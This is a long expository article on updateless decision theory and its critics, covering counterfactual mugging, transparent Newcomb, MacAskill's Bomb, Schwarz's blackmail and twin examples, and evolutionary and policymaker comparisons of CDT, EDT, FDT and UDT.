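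These verdicts assume that the agent gives no probability to being the simulation. For EDT, they also assume that she believes her choice is correlated with the simulation's. The set-up usually includes this belief, but EDT does not require it.

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if, in some cases, she would strictly prefer to commit early to a different choice from the one she makes when the time comes. CDT and EDT agents are both dynamically inconsistent. The more familiar examples come from impatience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who always plans to save for retirement but spends the money on a small indulgence whenever a chance to save arrives. Her preferences reverse because the value she places on a reward rises steeply as it gets close, and they would not reverse if she discounted future rewards at a constant rate.

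It wouldn't help the agent who meets Omega. She values money the same way before and after the toss, and she has updated correctly on the result. Yet an EDT agent who learned of the game before the toss would spend almost $4,950 on a device that forced her to pay on tails. The device would protect her from her own later reasoning, even though she expects that reasoning to contain no mistakes.

A UDT agent doesn't need the device, because she would choose the same policy at any time. This was part of the theory's appeal to people thinking about AI systems that can alter themselves. The LessWrong article points out that a dynamically inconsistent system has an incentive to rewrite its own decision procedure, which is risky. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which expected utility maximizers keep their properties over time, and studies several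 versions of UDT for this purpose. None of this proves that a person who has already seen tails has a reason to hand over $100, and critics say that handing it over would be irrational.

### Updating and consequences

UDT does not update on observations, and it counts more than the causal effects of a choice. One can accept either feature without the other, though they are easy to confuse. Transparent Newcomb, a variant of Newcomb's problem by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, helps to distinguish them.

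*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) analyzes transparent Newcomb, in which the agent sees the contents of both boxes before she chooses. As with the threat to open the opaque box, once an EDT agent has seen the contents, her choice gives her no further evidence about them, so she takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would. The predictor foresees this, so both agents usually find the million missing.

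An agent who takes one box whatever she sees gets the million. If she instead plans to take one box when the million is there and both when it isn't, either prediction would come true, and Meacham assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty. (He excludes an agent who takes both boxes only when the million is there, because no prediction about her could be correct.) So to earn the million, an agent needs a policy of taking one box even when that box is empty, although a predictor that never errs will never show her an empty box if she has this policy.

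| | Counts causal effects only | Counts what her choice is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| **Updates, then picks an act** | CDT. Newcomb: both boxes. Transparent Newcomb: both boxes. Counterfactual mugging: refuses. | EDT. Newcomb: one box. Transparent Newcomb: both boxes. Counterfactual mugging: refuses. |
| **Picks a policy from the prior** | Causal policy choice. One box, one box and pays if her plan can still affect the prediction; otherwise both boxes, both boxes and refuses. | UDT. Newcomb: one box. Transparent Newcomb: one box. Counterfactual mugging: pays. |

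Causal policy choice gives different answers in different cases because an agent can choose her plan too late to affect the prediction, as happened with the predictor that worked from her DNA at birth. UDT avoids this by considering what her algorithm returns. This differs slightly from the evidential question, but both give the same answers in these three problems.

A betting example that Meacham takes from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius shows that updating can hurt an EDT agent even when no predictor rewards her. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

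If the EDT agent hears that she will win, she prefers the Red Sox, since winning $2 is better than winning $1. If she hears that she will lose, she still prefers the Red Sox, since losing $1 is better than losing $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 overall. A CDT agent ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to win $7 overall. Betting on the Yankees is also the best policy from the prior, so UDT recommends it, as CDT does. An EDT agent who could bind herself before the first announcement would commit to the same policy.

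### Threats and promises

Alice tells Bob that if he steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. He steals something small. Carrying out the threat now would be more trouble than it could save her, so if she is a CDT agent, she lets the matter go.

Suppose Alice loses 10 units of utility from the theft and another 40 if she takes revenge. Bob always steals from people who let it go, and he steals from avengers one time in twenty. Alice then loses 10 units if her policy is to let it go, and an average of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units if her policy is revenge. Revenge is the better policy as long as Bob steals from avengers less than one time in five.

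In standard game theory, too, Bob won't steal if he knows that Alice would take revenge. Her threat and his restraint form a Nash equilibrium, because she loses nothing by making a threat she never has to carry out. But game theorists usually also require subgame perfection, which means that each player's plan must be the best one from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if everyone keeps to the plan. After a theft, revenge is not Alice's best move, so subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium. UDT drops this requirement. A UDT agent takes revenge if revenge is part of the policy that looked best from her prior.

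Promises have the same structure and make the policy look more attractive. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a woman from the desert only if he foresees that she will pay him once they reach town. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, assigns a utility of 0 to being left in the desert and 10 to getting home, and subtracts 1 for paying. Once she is in town, she gets 9 if she pays and 10 if she keeps the money. If she updates on being in town, she will keep the money, so the driver, foreseeing this, leaves her in the desert. A policy of paying is therefore worth 9, while a policy of keeping the money is worth 0.

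AlephNeil adds that UDT is a theory for a single player, who has to treat everyone else as part of the environment. Alice's calculation needs this assumption because it takes Bob's rates of theft as given. If Bob is also choosing a policy, he could decide to steal from everyone regardless of threats. If Alice took that policy as given, she would do better to let him steal, since she would lose 50 each time she took revenge and 10 each time she didn't. Each of them would like to set the policy that the other has to accept, and judging from the prior doesn't determine who will.

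### Keeping to a plan

Since the 1980s, philosophers including Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen had been defending agents who keep to their plans. Gauthier and McClennen held that a way of choosing must be judged by its results, so standard decision theory is at fault if it leads people into bad outcomes they could have avoided.

McClennen proposes resolute choice, in which an agent settles on a plan and later follows it without deciding again. According to Adrian Piper's *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he justifies this by its benefits to both her earlier and later selves. Both see the disadvantages of breaking the resolve, and both would rather keep it than suffer from conflict with each other. This justification fits the retirement saver well, but it fits Nesov's agent badly because that agent never made a plan and, on tails, her later self gains nothing from following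 one.

Piper points to a note in which McClennen allows that the resolution an agent would have made, had she considered the matter earlier, may bear on what she should do now, even if she made none. Piper argues that this follows once resolute choice no longer depends on maximizing utility, though McClennen didn't want to separate the two.

Meacham explicitly states a rule of this kind. He was answering Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who had discussed agents unable to bind themselves. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them all to Eve within two minutes, making each offer faster than the last. Eve values each piece by its size, with the whole apple worth 1 unit, but she loses 10 units for being expelled from Eden if she accepts infinitely many. Taking any one piece doesn't change whether she takes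 infinitely many, so she takes each one and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself, she would commit to taking only, say, the first hundred pieces. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that she does badly because she cannot bind herself, and that this does not count against the theory she followed.

Meacham replies that this only tells us she would have been all right in some other situation. It would be a fair excuse if every rule led Eve to disaster, but a rule can simply tell her to do what she would have bound herself to do. He calls his version cohesive decision theory. It scores a complete strategy CS by

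CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w. Here ic(w : CS) is the agent's initial probability for w on the supposition that she follows CS, and iu(w) is her initial utility for w. The supposition can be causal or evidential. She then performs the act that the best strategy prescribes for her present situation.

Cohesive decision theory is very close to UDT1.1, and Meacham reached it independently. His draft is dated May 20, 2009, about three months before Dai's post. The theory shares UDT's main advantage over the older accounts, since the agent doesn't need to have made a commitment or a plan, or even thought about the problem, beforehand. Nesov's problem gives the agent no chance to commit, but under the evidential version of Meacham's rule, the agent should still pay. UDT adds to this rule the idea that the chooser is a computation.

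Meacham admits that his rule, cohesive decision theory, also has odd results. In one example, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of the local bar but believes that she will probably start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so according to the rule she should go. The rule scores a strategy by how good it would be to follow it and ignores the chance that she won't. The same problem affects any theory that chooses among complete policies, unless it excludes the ones the agent can't carry out.

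### Why someone might pay

People who agree that Nesov's agent should pay don't all have the same reason. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) distinguishes four reasons why someone who isn't already a UDT agent might act like one, and argues that they support different behaviour.

Many people first try to justify paying by appealing to commitment. A CDT or EDT agent who expects to face unforeseen problems of this kind can resolve now to act, when one arises, as she would have wanted to commit herself to act today. The post calls the resulting theories "Son of CDT" and "Son of EDT". They can act differently if Omega turns up later and reveals that it made its prediction before she made the resolution. Son of CDT refuses to pay because the resolution can't have caused the prediction, while Son of EDT can still pay because the resolution is evidence of the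 kind of person Omega was predicting. If Omega arrives before she has resolved anything, commitment gives her no reason to pay. This is a serious limitation, because Nesov meant his agent to have nothing to rely on except the way she reasons.

An agent might also pay because she cares about what happens in the world where the coin came up heads. This motive can work for someone who has never committed to anything, but not for an orthodox CDT agent, because her payment doesn't cause anything in that world. AlephNeil defends UDT in this way, holding that all outcomes of a random event occur in parallel universes and that a person doesn't differ in principle from an automaton that functions identically. Nesov's stipulation about the coin blocks the simplest form of this defence, because it leaves hardly any heads worlds to benefit, and the agent then has to care about a world that may be merely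 possible. If Omega had used a digit of π instead of a coin, she would have to care about an impossible world, which is harder still.

The simulation argument for one-boxing also carries over, since the agent might be a simulation whose choice causes the real agent to receive $10,000. However, this conflicts slightly with the assumption that Omega is honest, because Omega would be telling a simulated person that the coin came up tails when it didn't. Omega could also simulate a version of her with different goals. If she wants paperclips and her simulated counterpart wants staplers, the counterpart has no reason to help her.

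The post's author thinks the case for UDT comes mostly from distrust of its rivals. Unlike UDT, theories that update require an agent to assign a probability to being one copy of herself rather than another, and the rules for assigning such probabilities can lead her to accept sets of bets that together guarantee a loss.

*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests leaving decision theory unchanged and treating the payment as something like cooperation with one's past self. It claims that this gives the same recommendations and is easier to accept. This sounds natural for the hitchhiker, who was desperate for a lift an hour ago. But Nesov's agent had never heard of Omega before the toss, so she would have to do what her past self would have asked, which is the step McClennen allowed in his note.

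## Does the best policy give a reason to act?

Nesov's agent first heard of Omega after the coin had landed, but if she had heard earlier, she would have wanted to be someone who pays. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that, but they disagree about what it implies for her once she has seen tails. On the updateless view, she should follow the policy that looked best from the prior. Academic decision theorists usually hold that a good policy can require a bad act, and that she should avoid the act if she still can.

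These critics have mostly written about FDT, but their best-known examples depend on premises that UDT shares. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a hostile blog post, estimates that at most a handful of academic decision theorists accept FDT.

### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs her $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to see which box she would take. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left, and otherwise left that box empty. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the prediction was Right and the bomb is therefore in Left. The agent is the last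 person in the universe, has a happy life, and knows that nobody will ever predict her choices again.

She should pay the $100 according to CDT and EDT, but take Left according to FDT. FDT treats her choice and the predictor's simulation as depending on one decision function. If that function returned "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too, and there would be no bomb. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends this kind of dependence with a calculator example. If you predict that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42, your prediction and the calculator's display both depend on addition, although neither causes the other.

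MacAskill thinks the verdict violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he thinks any decision theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. You could object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. He replies that an agent is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would support the same conclusion.

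UDT also takes Left, on modest assumptions. Suppose burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing D dollars. A policy of always taking Left costs her D/10²⁴ on average, and a policy of taking Right when she sees a bomb costs almost exactly $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless D is above about 10²⁶. (An agent who would not accept any risk of burning to save money can take Right with UDT's blessing.)

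UDT and FDT both assume here that the agent chooses for all her instances, including the one in the predictor's simulation, and that she doesn't discard the cases in which she would have seen something else. Guaranteed Payoffs conflicts with the second assumption. UDT doesn't need FDT's causal diagrams to reach this verdict, so Bomb would still be an objection to UDT even if someone answered MacAskill's separate complaint that nothing settles whether two physical processes compute the same function.

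MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees, and a commenter on his post showed that UDT's recommendation depends on it. If the simulation sees an empty Left box, it takes Left, as anyone would. How the agent responds to a bomb then has no influence on the prediction, so UDT recommends taking Right, as MacAskill does.

If the simulation sees a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. Someone who cares only about herself could reason that she should choose Right, because Left will burn her if she is real, and if she is simulated her choice won't matter to her, since the simulation ends once she has chosen. UDT can't be used to make this argument, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world, and those don't include which person is "me". Another commenter pointed out that even this selfish person would commit to Left before opening her eyes. The first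 replied that she hadn't in fact done so, and that he didn't know how to show her she was wrong to choose Right.

### Losing at very good odds

Abram Demski, who has worked on UDT for years, replied to MacAskill that the odds are a trillion trillion to one that agents who would take Left do better. He compared complaining about the one who meets a bomb to calling a good bet irrational because it lost. When he says that UDT gets the most utility, he means that it has the highest expected utility under its own prior.

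This analogy leaves out what makes Bomb hard, which is that the agent can still take Right and live, whereas a gambler who has lost can't take back her bet. Demski's side can answer that only agents who wouldn't take Right at this point ever had the good odds. That is true, but it explains why the agent should have wanted to be that kind of agent, which the critics already grant.

Demski also argues more generally that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite procedure for putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do under that procedure. MacAskill's description supplies a procedure because it includes a predictor with an error rate. Under that procedure, nearly everyone who would take Left finds no bomb and keeps her $100. If MacAskill had said only that one box contains a bomb and the other costs $100, UDT would take Right.

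MacAskill finds this standard unconvincing and offers a counterexample. Someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, tastes both, and discovers that she prefers hummus. He says that, judged by her prior, she should still order avocado. This is mistaken because the best policy, judged by her prior, is to order whichever sandwich she turns out to like, just as it is best to carry an umbrella only when the barometer reads low. So under UDT she orders hummus.

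Defenders of FDT disagree about how to describe what happens to the agent in Bomb. Some say that if she takes Left, there will never have been a bomb. Others accept that she burns, but say this is worth it for the cases in which she keeps $100. The second description fits the case better, since the predictor can make mistakes and the bomb is in plain view.

### Blackmail, twins and an ungrateful child

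Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, starts from the standard view that people are sometimes better off being irrational. In one example from his *On Functional Decision Theory*, Stormy knows of an indiscretion of Donald's and considers blackmailing him. If he is rational and would pay, she blackmails him. If he would expose her instead, even though that would hurt him more than paying, she leaves him alone.

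Schwarz then makes the stakes extreme. You can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. He calls this advice insane: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He assumes that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and under UDT you should refuse only if she is reliable enough. Suppose ruin would cost you $1,000,000 and she blackmails everyone who would pay. Refusing is then the better policy only if she blackmails fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse.

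His second example, a version of the dilemma between two identical programs, doesn't involve updating. Twinky and her clone each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Each cares only about her own sentence. Schwarz thinks Twinky should confess, for the same reason Lewis would take the thousand, but according to FDT and UDT she should stay silent.

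In his third example, transparent Newcomb, an agent who sees $1,000,000 in the box can take $1,001,000, but FDT requires her to leave $1,000 behind.

In Schwarz's last example, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make his life miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If not having children were the right choice under FDT, the son might well never have been born, so under FDT he should have them. Schwarz points out that FDT agents in this situation have much worse lives than CDT agents.

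UDT can give the same advice if the father counts as an instance of the son's computation and the son's prior doesn't take his existence for granted. Suppose a miserable life with children is worth 10 to him, a childless life 50, and never existing 0. Let p be the probability that, if he refrained, his father would have refrained too. Having children is worth 10 and refraining is worth 50(1 − p), so he should have children if p is above 0.8. Schwarz compares only the lives of people who exist, among whom those who refrain are better off by 40, while UDT also counts the cases in which the son was never born.

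Schwarz admits that calling a recommendation insane isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also concedes that refusing blackmail and cooperating with one's twin have advantages, and that evolution might favour them. But he would get those advantages by changing what agents want. If Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, staying silent never increases their combined years in prison, and it reduces the total by eight if the clone is silent too. If Donald is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, CDT recommends refusing. These agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but this doesn't worry Schwarz because he thinks that situation practically never arises.

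### Judging acts and judging policies

Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions. MacAskill distinguishes what makes an act right from the procedure an agent should use to choose acts. In chess, for example, checkmate determines who wins, but a player needs other rules to get there, such as not bringing the queen out too early. He reads CDT and EDT as accounts of what makes an act right, and thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly defend FDT as a good procedure. Which procedure is best depends on the world, and if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that his child followed a different one.

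His alternative, global CDT, uses one theory to evaluate everything. It says that the right act, the right character and the right set of rules are each the one with the best expected effects. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even though a cooperator's character is the right one to have, since other people respond to your character.

Global CDT recovers much of what makes UDT attractive, but the two still differ about policies. In Bomb, the agent will never meet another predictor, so a disposition to take Left can only kill her. Global CDT therefore recommends both taking Right and being disposed to take it. Nesov's agent is in the same position after tails, because she can no longer gain anything by becoming someone who pays. UDT recommends being disposed to take Left in Bomb and to pay in Nesov's case, because it evaluates dispositions from the prior. Even if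 we separate policies from acts, we still have to decide whether to evaluate policies from the prior or from what the agent now knows.

Cole Wyeth proposes a similar division. Roughly, action theory is about what to do at a particular moment, policy theory is about which complete policy to adopt, and agent theory is about agents as we find them in the world. CDT and EDT would then belong to action theory and UDT to policy theory, so UDT would no longer be a rival to the other two.

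Schmied, who suggested treating the payment to Omega as cooperation with one's past self, would also give the new name "commitment theory" to what people on LessWrong have been studying. It starts from a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Commitment theory would cover when to bind ourselves to choices that are irrational according to decision theory.

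Schmied retells Bomb with a glitter bomb in the Right box, whose mess would take hours to clean up. The agent weeps, curses Omega for its mistake, reaches for Right, and finally takes Left because she can't betray her past self. This makes the choice easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that she is right to make it, and Schmied doubts that the framing ultimately works. Dai objected that the framing concedes too much. Until someone had ruled out a theory on which we should do what is rational at all times, he didn't want to accept that we should force our future selves to be irrational.

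### Demski's case against a truce

Demski has argued against these reconciliations at greater length. Philosophers usually define a decision problem as an agent's beliefs and a list of available acts. Demski thinks this describes only one point within a problem. On his definition, a decision problem takes a whole decision procedure as input and returns a history of the world and a utility. It can run the procedure several times, for example once to make a prediction and again to make the real choice, but it has no access to the procedure's code.

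This definition shows when an agent doesn't fit into a problem. In the smoking lesion problem, a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless and pleasant. CDT recommends smoking to everyone, so agents who know that they follow CDT can't believe that smoking is a sign of the gene among people like them. If the problem stipulates that they believe it, their belief is false, and it would be unfair to blame their decision theory for the result. Transparent Newcomb doesn't have this defect, because we can calculate what happens to an agent who follows any given procedure. One-boxers do better on average.

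Demski concludes that UDT is optimal for problems of this kind, as long as the agents' expectations about what they will observe are accurate. The conclusion depends on judging a procedure by its average result over the whole problem. Someone who asks what to do about the bomb in front of her can reject that standard. Unlike CDT and EDT, UDT also needs a prior, which Demski's problems don't supply and which can turn out badly. Demski admits that this is a real drawback.

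His other argument, which doesn't rely on averages, compares an agent's decisions to the parts of an animal. Those parts mostly serve common purposes, as when the heart pumps blood or a shark's skin helps it glide through the water. An agent's decisions should fit together in the same way, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. If she should plan to pay Omega under one theory but refuse under another when the time comes, the two theories together treat her as two agents in conflict.

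This is a good reason to be dissatisfied with a truce on which both pieces of advice are right, but it is less clearly a reason to favour the plan over the act. After the coin lands tails, an agent who updates no longer wants to win the prize on heads, so she may not share her earlier self's purpose. Demski allows that an agent's purposes can change as she learns, and that some updating may then be right.

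In his comments on MacAskill's post, he added a test that doesn't require the two sides to agree on a standard. If CDT and EDT agents could choose a decision procedure for later problems, they would often choose FDT over their own theory, while FDT agents would keep theirs. Dai found a case where CDT agents would not want to switch.

### The CDT agents in Dai's population

In 2023 Dai described a population of mostly UDT agents with a few CDT agents. Each agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma against a random opponent, without knowing which kind of agent the opponent is. Suppose that one agent in a hundred follows CDT, and that each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1.

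A UDT agent chooses for all the UDT agents at once. If they cooperate, each earns 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 1 = 6.94 on average, and if they defect, everyone earns 4, so they cooperate. The CDT agents defect and earn 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 4 = 9.94 on average. If a fraction c of the population follows CDT, cooperating UDT agents earn 7 − 6c and CDT agents earn 10 − 6c. Once c is above one half, the UDT agents do better to defect, and everyone earns 4. For any c, the CDT agents earn at least as much as the UDT agents.

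So a CDT agent who rewrote herself to follow UDT would lose about 3. A UDT agent wouldn't want to switch either, because she expects that the others would switch too, leaving them all with 4. Dai thought this weakened one of the main arguments for UDT, that other agents would choose to become more like it.

Some readers replied that the CDT agents profit only because they are a small group that behaves differently, and that a minority of UDT agents could do the same. Suppose everyone follows UDT, and one agent in a hundred wakes in a red room while the others wake in blue ones. If only the agents in red rooms defected, they would earn 9.94 and the others 6.94. But under a prior that doesn't specify the colour of the agent's room, that policy is worth 0.99 × 6.94 + 0.01 × 9.94 = 6.97, less than the 7 from cooperating in both kinds of room. A UDT agent in a red room therefore cooperates. The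 minority can earn the extra money only if its members update on the colour, or if each agent's prior already specifies the colour of her room.

Dai's comparison holds the other agents' behaviour fixed, and nobody can see who follows CDT. A CDT agent therefore gets the same treatment as a UDT agent and keeps the gain from defecting.

### When opponents can recognise each other

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) uses the same payoffs but gives each player a signal that identifies her opponent's type with 90% accuracy. The population starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and Cooperators, who cooperate with everyone. FDT agents cooperate only when the signal identifies the opponent as another FDT agent. In the first generation, FDT agents earn 6.8 on average, CDT agents 6.1 and Cooperators 3.1.

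FDT agents do slightly worse than CDT agents against two of the three types. They earn 3.85 against CDT agents, where a CDT agent would earn 4, and 9.85 against Cooperators, where a CDT agent would earn 10. Their whole advantage comes from meeting other FDT agents, against whom they earn 6.7 and a CDT agent would earn 4.3.

Topper then simulated 10,000 agents over many generations, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. FDT agents usually took over. When the signal was at most 60% accurate, they always defected and did no better than CDT agents, but an accuracy of about 65% was enough for them to dominate eventually. They also took over populations that CDT agents initially dominated, although this required occasional random mutations.

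Topper concludes that FDT never does worse than CDT and that CDT agents can't invade an FDT population. This doesn't carry over to UDT, because Topper's agents update on the signal before choosing how to respond. The difference shows up when CDT agents are rare. With Topper's payoffs and no Cooperators, the average earnings are:

| Population | Majority earns | CDT agents earn |
|---|---|---|
| 99% UDT, 1% CDT, no signal | 6.94 | 9.94 |
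| 99% FDT, 1% CDT, signal, choosing by Topper's rule | 6.67 | 4.30 |
| 99% UDT, 1% CDT, signal, choosing the best policy from the prior | 6.94 | 9.94 |

About 85% of the agents that the signal identifies as CDT agents aren't CDT agents, because real ones are so rare. An agent who updates still defects against them, since each of them will probably cooperate with her anyway. A UDT agent takes into account that the same policy would make other UDT agents defect against her when the signal misidentifies her. Judged from the prior, it is better to ignore the signal until CDT agents make up about 5% of the population. UDT agents therefore earn more than Topper's FDT agents, but they let a small number of CDT agents earn even more. Evolution favors agents who earn more than the others, but UDT doesn't try to maximize relative earnings.

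Topper also ran transparent Newcomb, with rewards of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The predictor responds only to what an agent would do on seeing both boxes full. The expected payoff is 9,910 for FDT agents and 1,100 for CDT agents. FDT spread through the population very quickly. In this game, an agent's decision theory affects both what she does and what the predictor gives her, and there is no opponent to exploit.

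### Teaching everyone the same theory

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that philosophers often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Sjölander measures performance by the average utility that would result if a policymaker could get the whole population to follow a theory, perhaps through education.

For Newcomb's problem, let x be the small sum and z the large one. Compared with a population of one-boxing EDT agents, a population of CDT agents gains x each by taking both boxes. But teaching them CDT may also raise the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. If it rises by Δ, they lose zΔ on average, so CDT does better if

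Δ < x / z

With the usual payoffs, the threshold is 0.001. Sjölander doesn't test UDT, but any theory that always one-boxes would score the same as EDT, because Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats theories alike if they recommend the same act.

If the predictor is right with probability r whichever theory people follow, Δ is 2r − 1, and one-boxing does better when r is above 0.5005, the figure Lewis found for EDT. But we can't infer Δ from a predictor's accuracy in today's population. Suppose the predictor relies on people's age and sex, which happen to correlate with their choices. It might be right 90% of the time, but teaching everyone a different decision theory wouldn't change its predictions, so Δ would be zero and CDT would do better by x. If the predictor can detect the theory itself, say from neural activity, Δ could be as high as 1.

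Sjölander also proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT when the agents' beliefs are accurate and their decision theory affects their utility only through what they do. One-boxing can win by this measure only if the predictor also responds to the agent's decision theory.

The agents in this model don't interact, but the same measure also applies to Dai's prisoner's dilemma. Everyone earns 7 if they all follow UDT and 4 if they all follow CDT, so the policymaker should teach UDT, but a student who secretly kept following CDT would then earn almost 10.

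## The agent as a computation

The UDT agents in Dai's prisoner's dilemma cooperate because each treats her own choice as deciding what the others do. This is reasonable if they all run the same program. But teaching UDT to human students would not make them copies of each other, and it isn't obvious that any of them could reason this way about the others. Since UDT identifies the agent with a computation, it needs a way to tell which things in the world carry out that computation.

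### One algorithm in many places

Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it in *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), used the Sleeping Beauty problem to illustrate this identification. Beauty wakes on Monday and, depending on a coin toss, perhaps again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. It is one day or the other, and she can't tell which, but on Slepnev's reading of UDT she can act as if there were no fact about it. Until she learns the day, she should think of it as both: "You're all your copies at once."

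A reader asked how this could apply to counterfactual mugging, where the agent learns which way the coin fell. cousin_it answered that her act if the coin lands tails and Omega's prediction of that act if it lands heads both still depend logically on her present state. Her "copies" therefore include Omega's calculation in a world she knows she isn't in, as well as any bodies that share her view.

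McAllister objects to describing UDT as a method for deciding under self-locating uncertainty. You can only wonder which copy "you" are if "you" refers to one particular physical instance. Under UDT, "you" refers to the abstract algorithm responsible for the decision, and there is only one such algorithm. The agent is still uncertain about what the algorithm will return and what will follow from it, but this is logical uncertainty, like being unsure of the answer to a sum you haven't finished.

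These two readings differ slightly. Slepnev's is advice about how to act, and the woman who woke up next door to her duplicate can follow it while still wondering which room she is in. McAllister's is a claim about what "you" refers to. If the woman accepts it, her question has no single answer, because the algorithm is running in both rooms. UDT's calculations require only the advice, and they contain no term for which instance is calculating.

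### Control in a deterministic world

A deterministic program's code settles its output for each input before anyone runs it. A program that finds this output by comparing options and returning the best one both discovers its choice and makes it. For example, a deterministic chess program captures the queen because its search found that capturing wins, and it would have made another move if the search had found something better. Control in this sense requires that the output depend on how the options compare, not that the same code could return different outputs for the same input.

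Anything that depends on the output then also depends on the comparison. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines two copies of a deterministic AI system in distant, identical rooms, each with a whiteboard. Either copy can make words appear on the far board by writing them on its own board, but it will fail if someone offers it ten million dollars to make the two boards differ.

Carlsmith also considers a version of this case in which the two copies run at different times. Someone stores a copy of the AI on Monday, and the original makes its choice on Friday. Anyone who later runs the stored copy on Friday's inputs will get the same choice. The original hasn't changed anything about Monday, because the stored copy was always going to return that output. But the original's deliberation determined which output that was. He distinguishes changing something from controlling it. If changing the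 future means making it first one way and then another, nobody can do that in a deterministic world either.

Soares, who co-wrote the paper on FDT, thinks it is misleading to say that one copy controls the other. In his view, the calculation they share governs both. He gives the example of two people in a stag hunt, a game in which both do best if they hunt the stag together, but anyone who hunts it alone does badly. They do the same bit of arithmetic and make the same choice. If you asked each of them to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, the pictures would differ, because drawing one involves their whole personalities. The calculation two agents share can therefore be much smaller than a person. Soares says that he can't control the past himself, but that the small calculation can control what comes after each of its instances, including early ones.

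The puzzle about alternatives also arises for CDT, since under determinism a CDT agent compares acts that the past and the laws of nature rule out. Adam Elga has used this to pose a dilemma for CDT. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends CDT against it, partly by examining how laws can act as predictors. UDT adds the requirement that an agent who supposes a different output must suppose it in every instance at once.

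### When two things make the same decision

The strictest test counts two agents as instances of the same computation only if they are in the same physical state. The duplicated woman and her double pass this test as long as their rooms match exactly. They fail it if one gets a blue hat and the other a red one, even though hat color doesn't affect whether either would take one box or two.

Comparing agents by their source code ignores the hardware, so the two identical programs that can each take or leave $1,000 pass this test on any pair of machines. Identical code also guarantees that two programs break ties in the same way, which UDT1.1 requires when it plays against its own numbered copy. However, renaming a single variable in one program makes the source code different without changing what the program does.

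We could instead require the same algorithm, meaning the same steps in whatever language. A line-by-line translation from one programming language to another would then count. But it is often unclear whether two procedures have the same steps, as when one program adds a column of figures from the top and another adds it from the bottom. This test also excludes a predictor who works out the agent's choice by a shortcut.

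Such a predictor can still count if we require only the same input-output function, as with two calculators of different design that always show the same sums. But few real predictors would match an agent on every input. Soares's example is Omicron, who doesn't know what you will draw but can easily tell whether you will take one box. To include Omicron, we have to require agreement only on the inputs that matter to the decision. Dai's 2009 post already allowed for this by letting the agent's choice affect programs that agree with S on only some inputs.

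Loosening the test to require only matching outputs would count coincidences as instances. Suppose the agent cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against a machine that always cooperates. Their outputs match on the only input that matters, but if she had defected, the machine would still have cooperated and she would have earned more. To count as an instance, the machine would also have to defect if she did. Comparing their actual behaviour can't establish this, because she doesn't defect. Requiring identical code guarantees it but excludes most predictors.

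### One piece of code or two

Dai ran into this difficulty soon after publishing his algorithm. He had written a world program for a version of transparent Newcomb, in which his agent takes one box. A critic on LessWrong asked when two computations in the real world should appear as the same piece of code in such a program.

In Dai's version, the predictor examines S, and S then makes the choice. The critic wrote a version where the predictor examines S1, a fixed program that in fact gives the same answers as S. Suppose that S one-boxes when it sees the million, so S1 does too. For the ordinary transparent problem, the payouts are:

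| | If S one-boxes on seeing the million | If S two-boxes on seeing the million |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor examines S | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Predictor examines S1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

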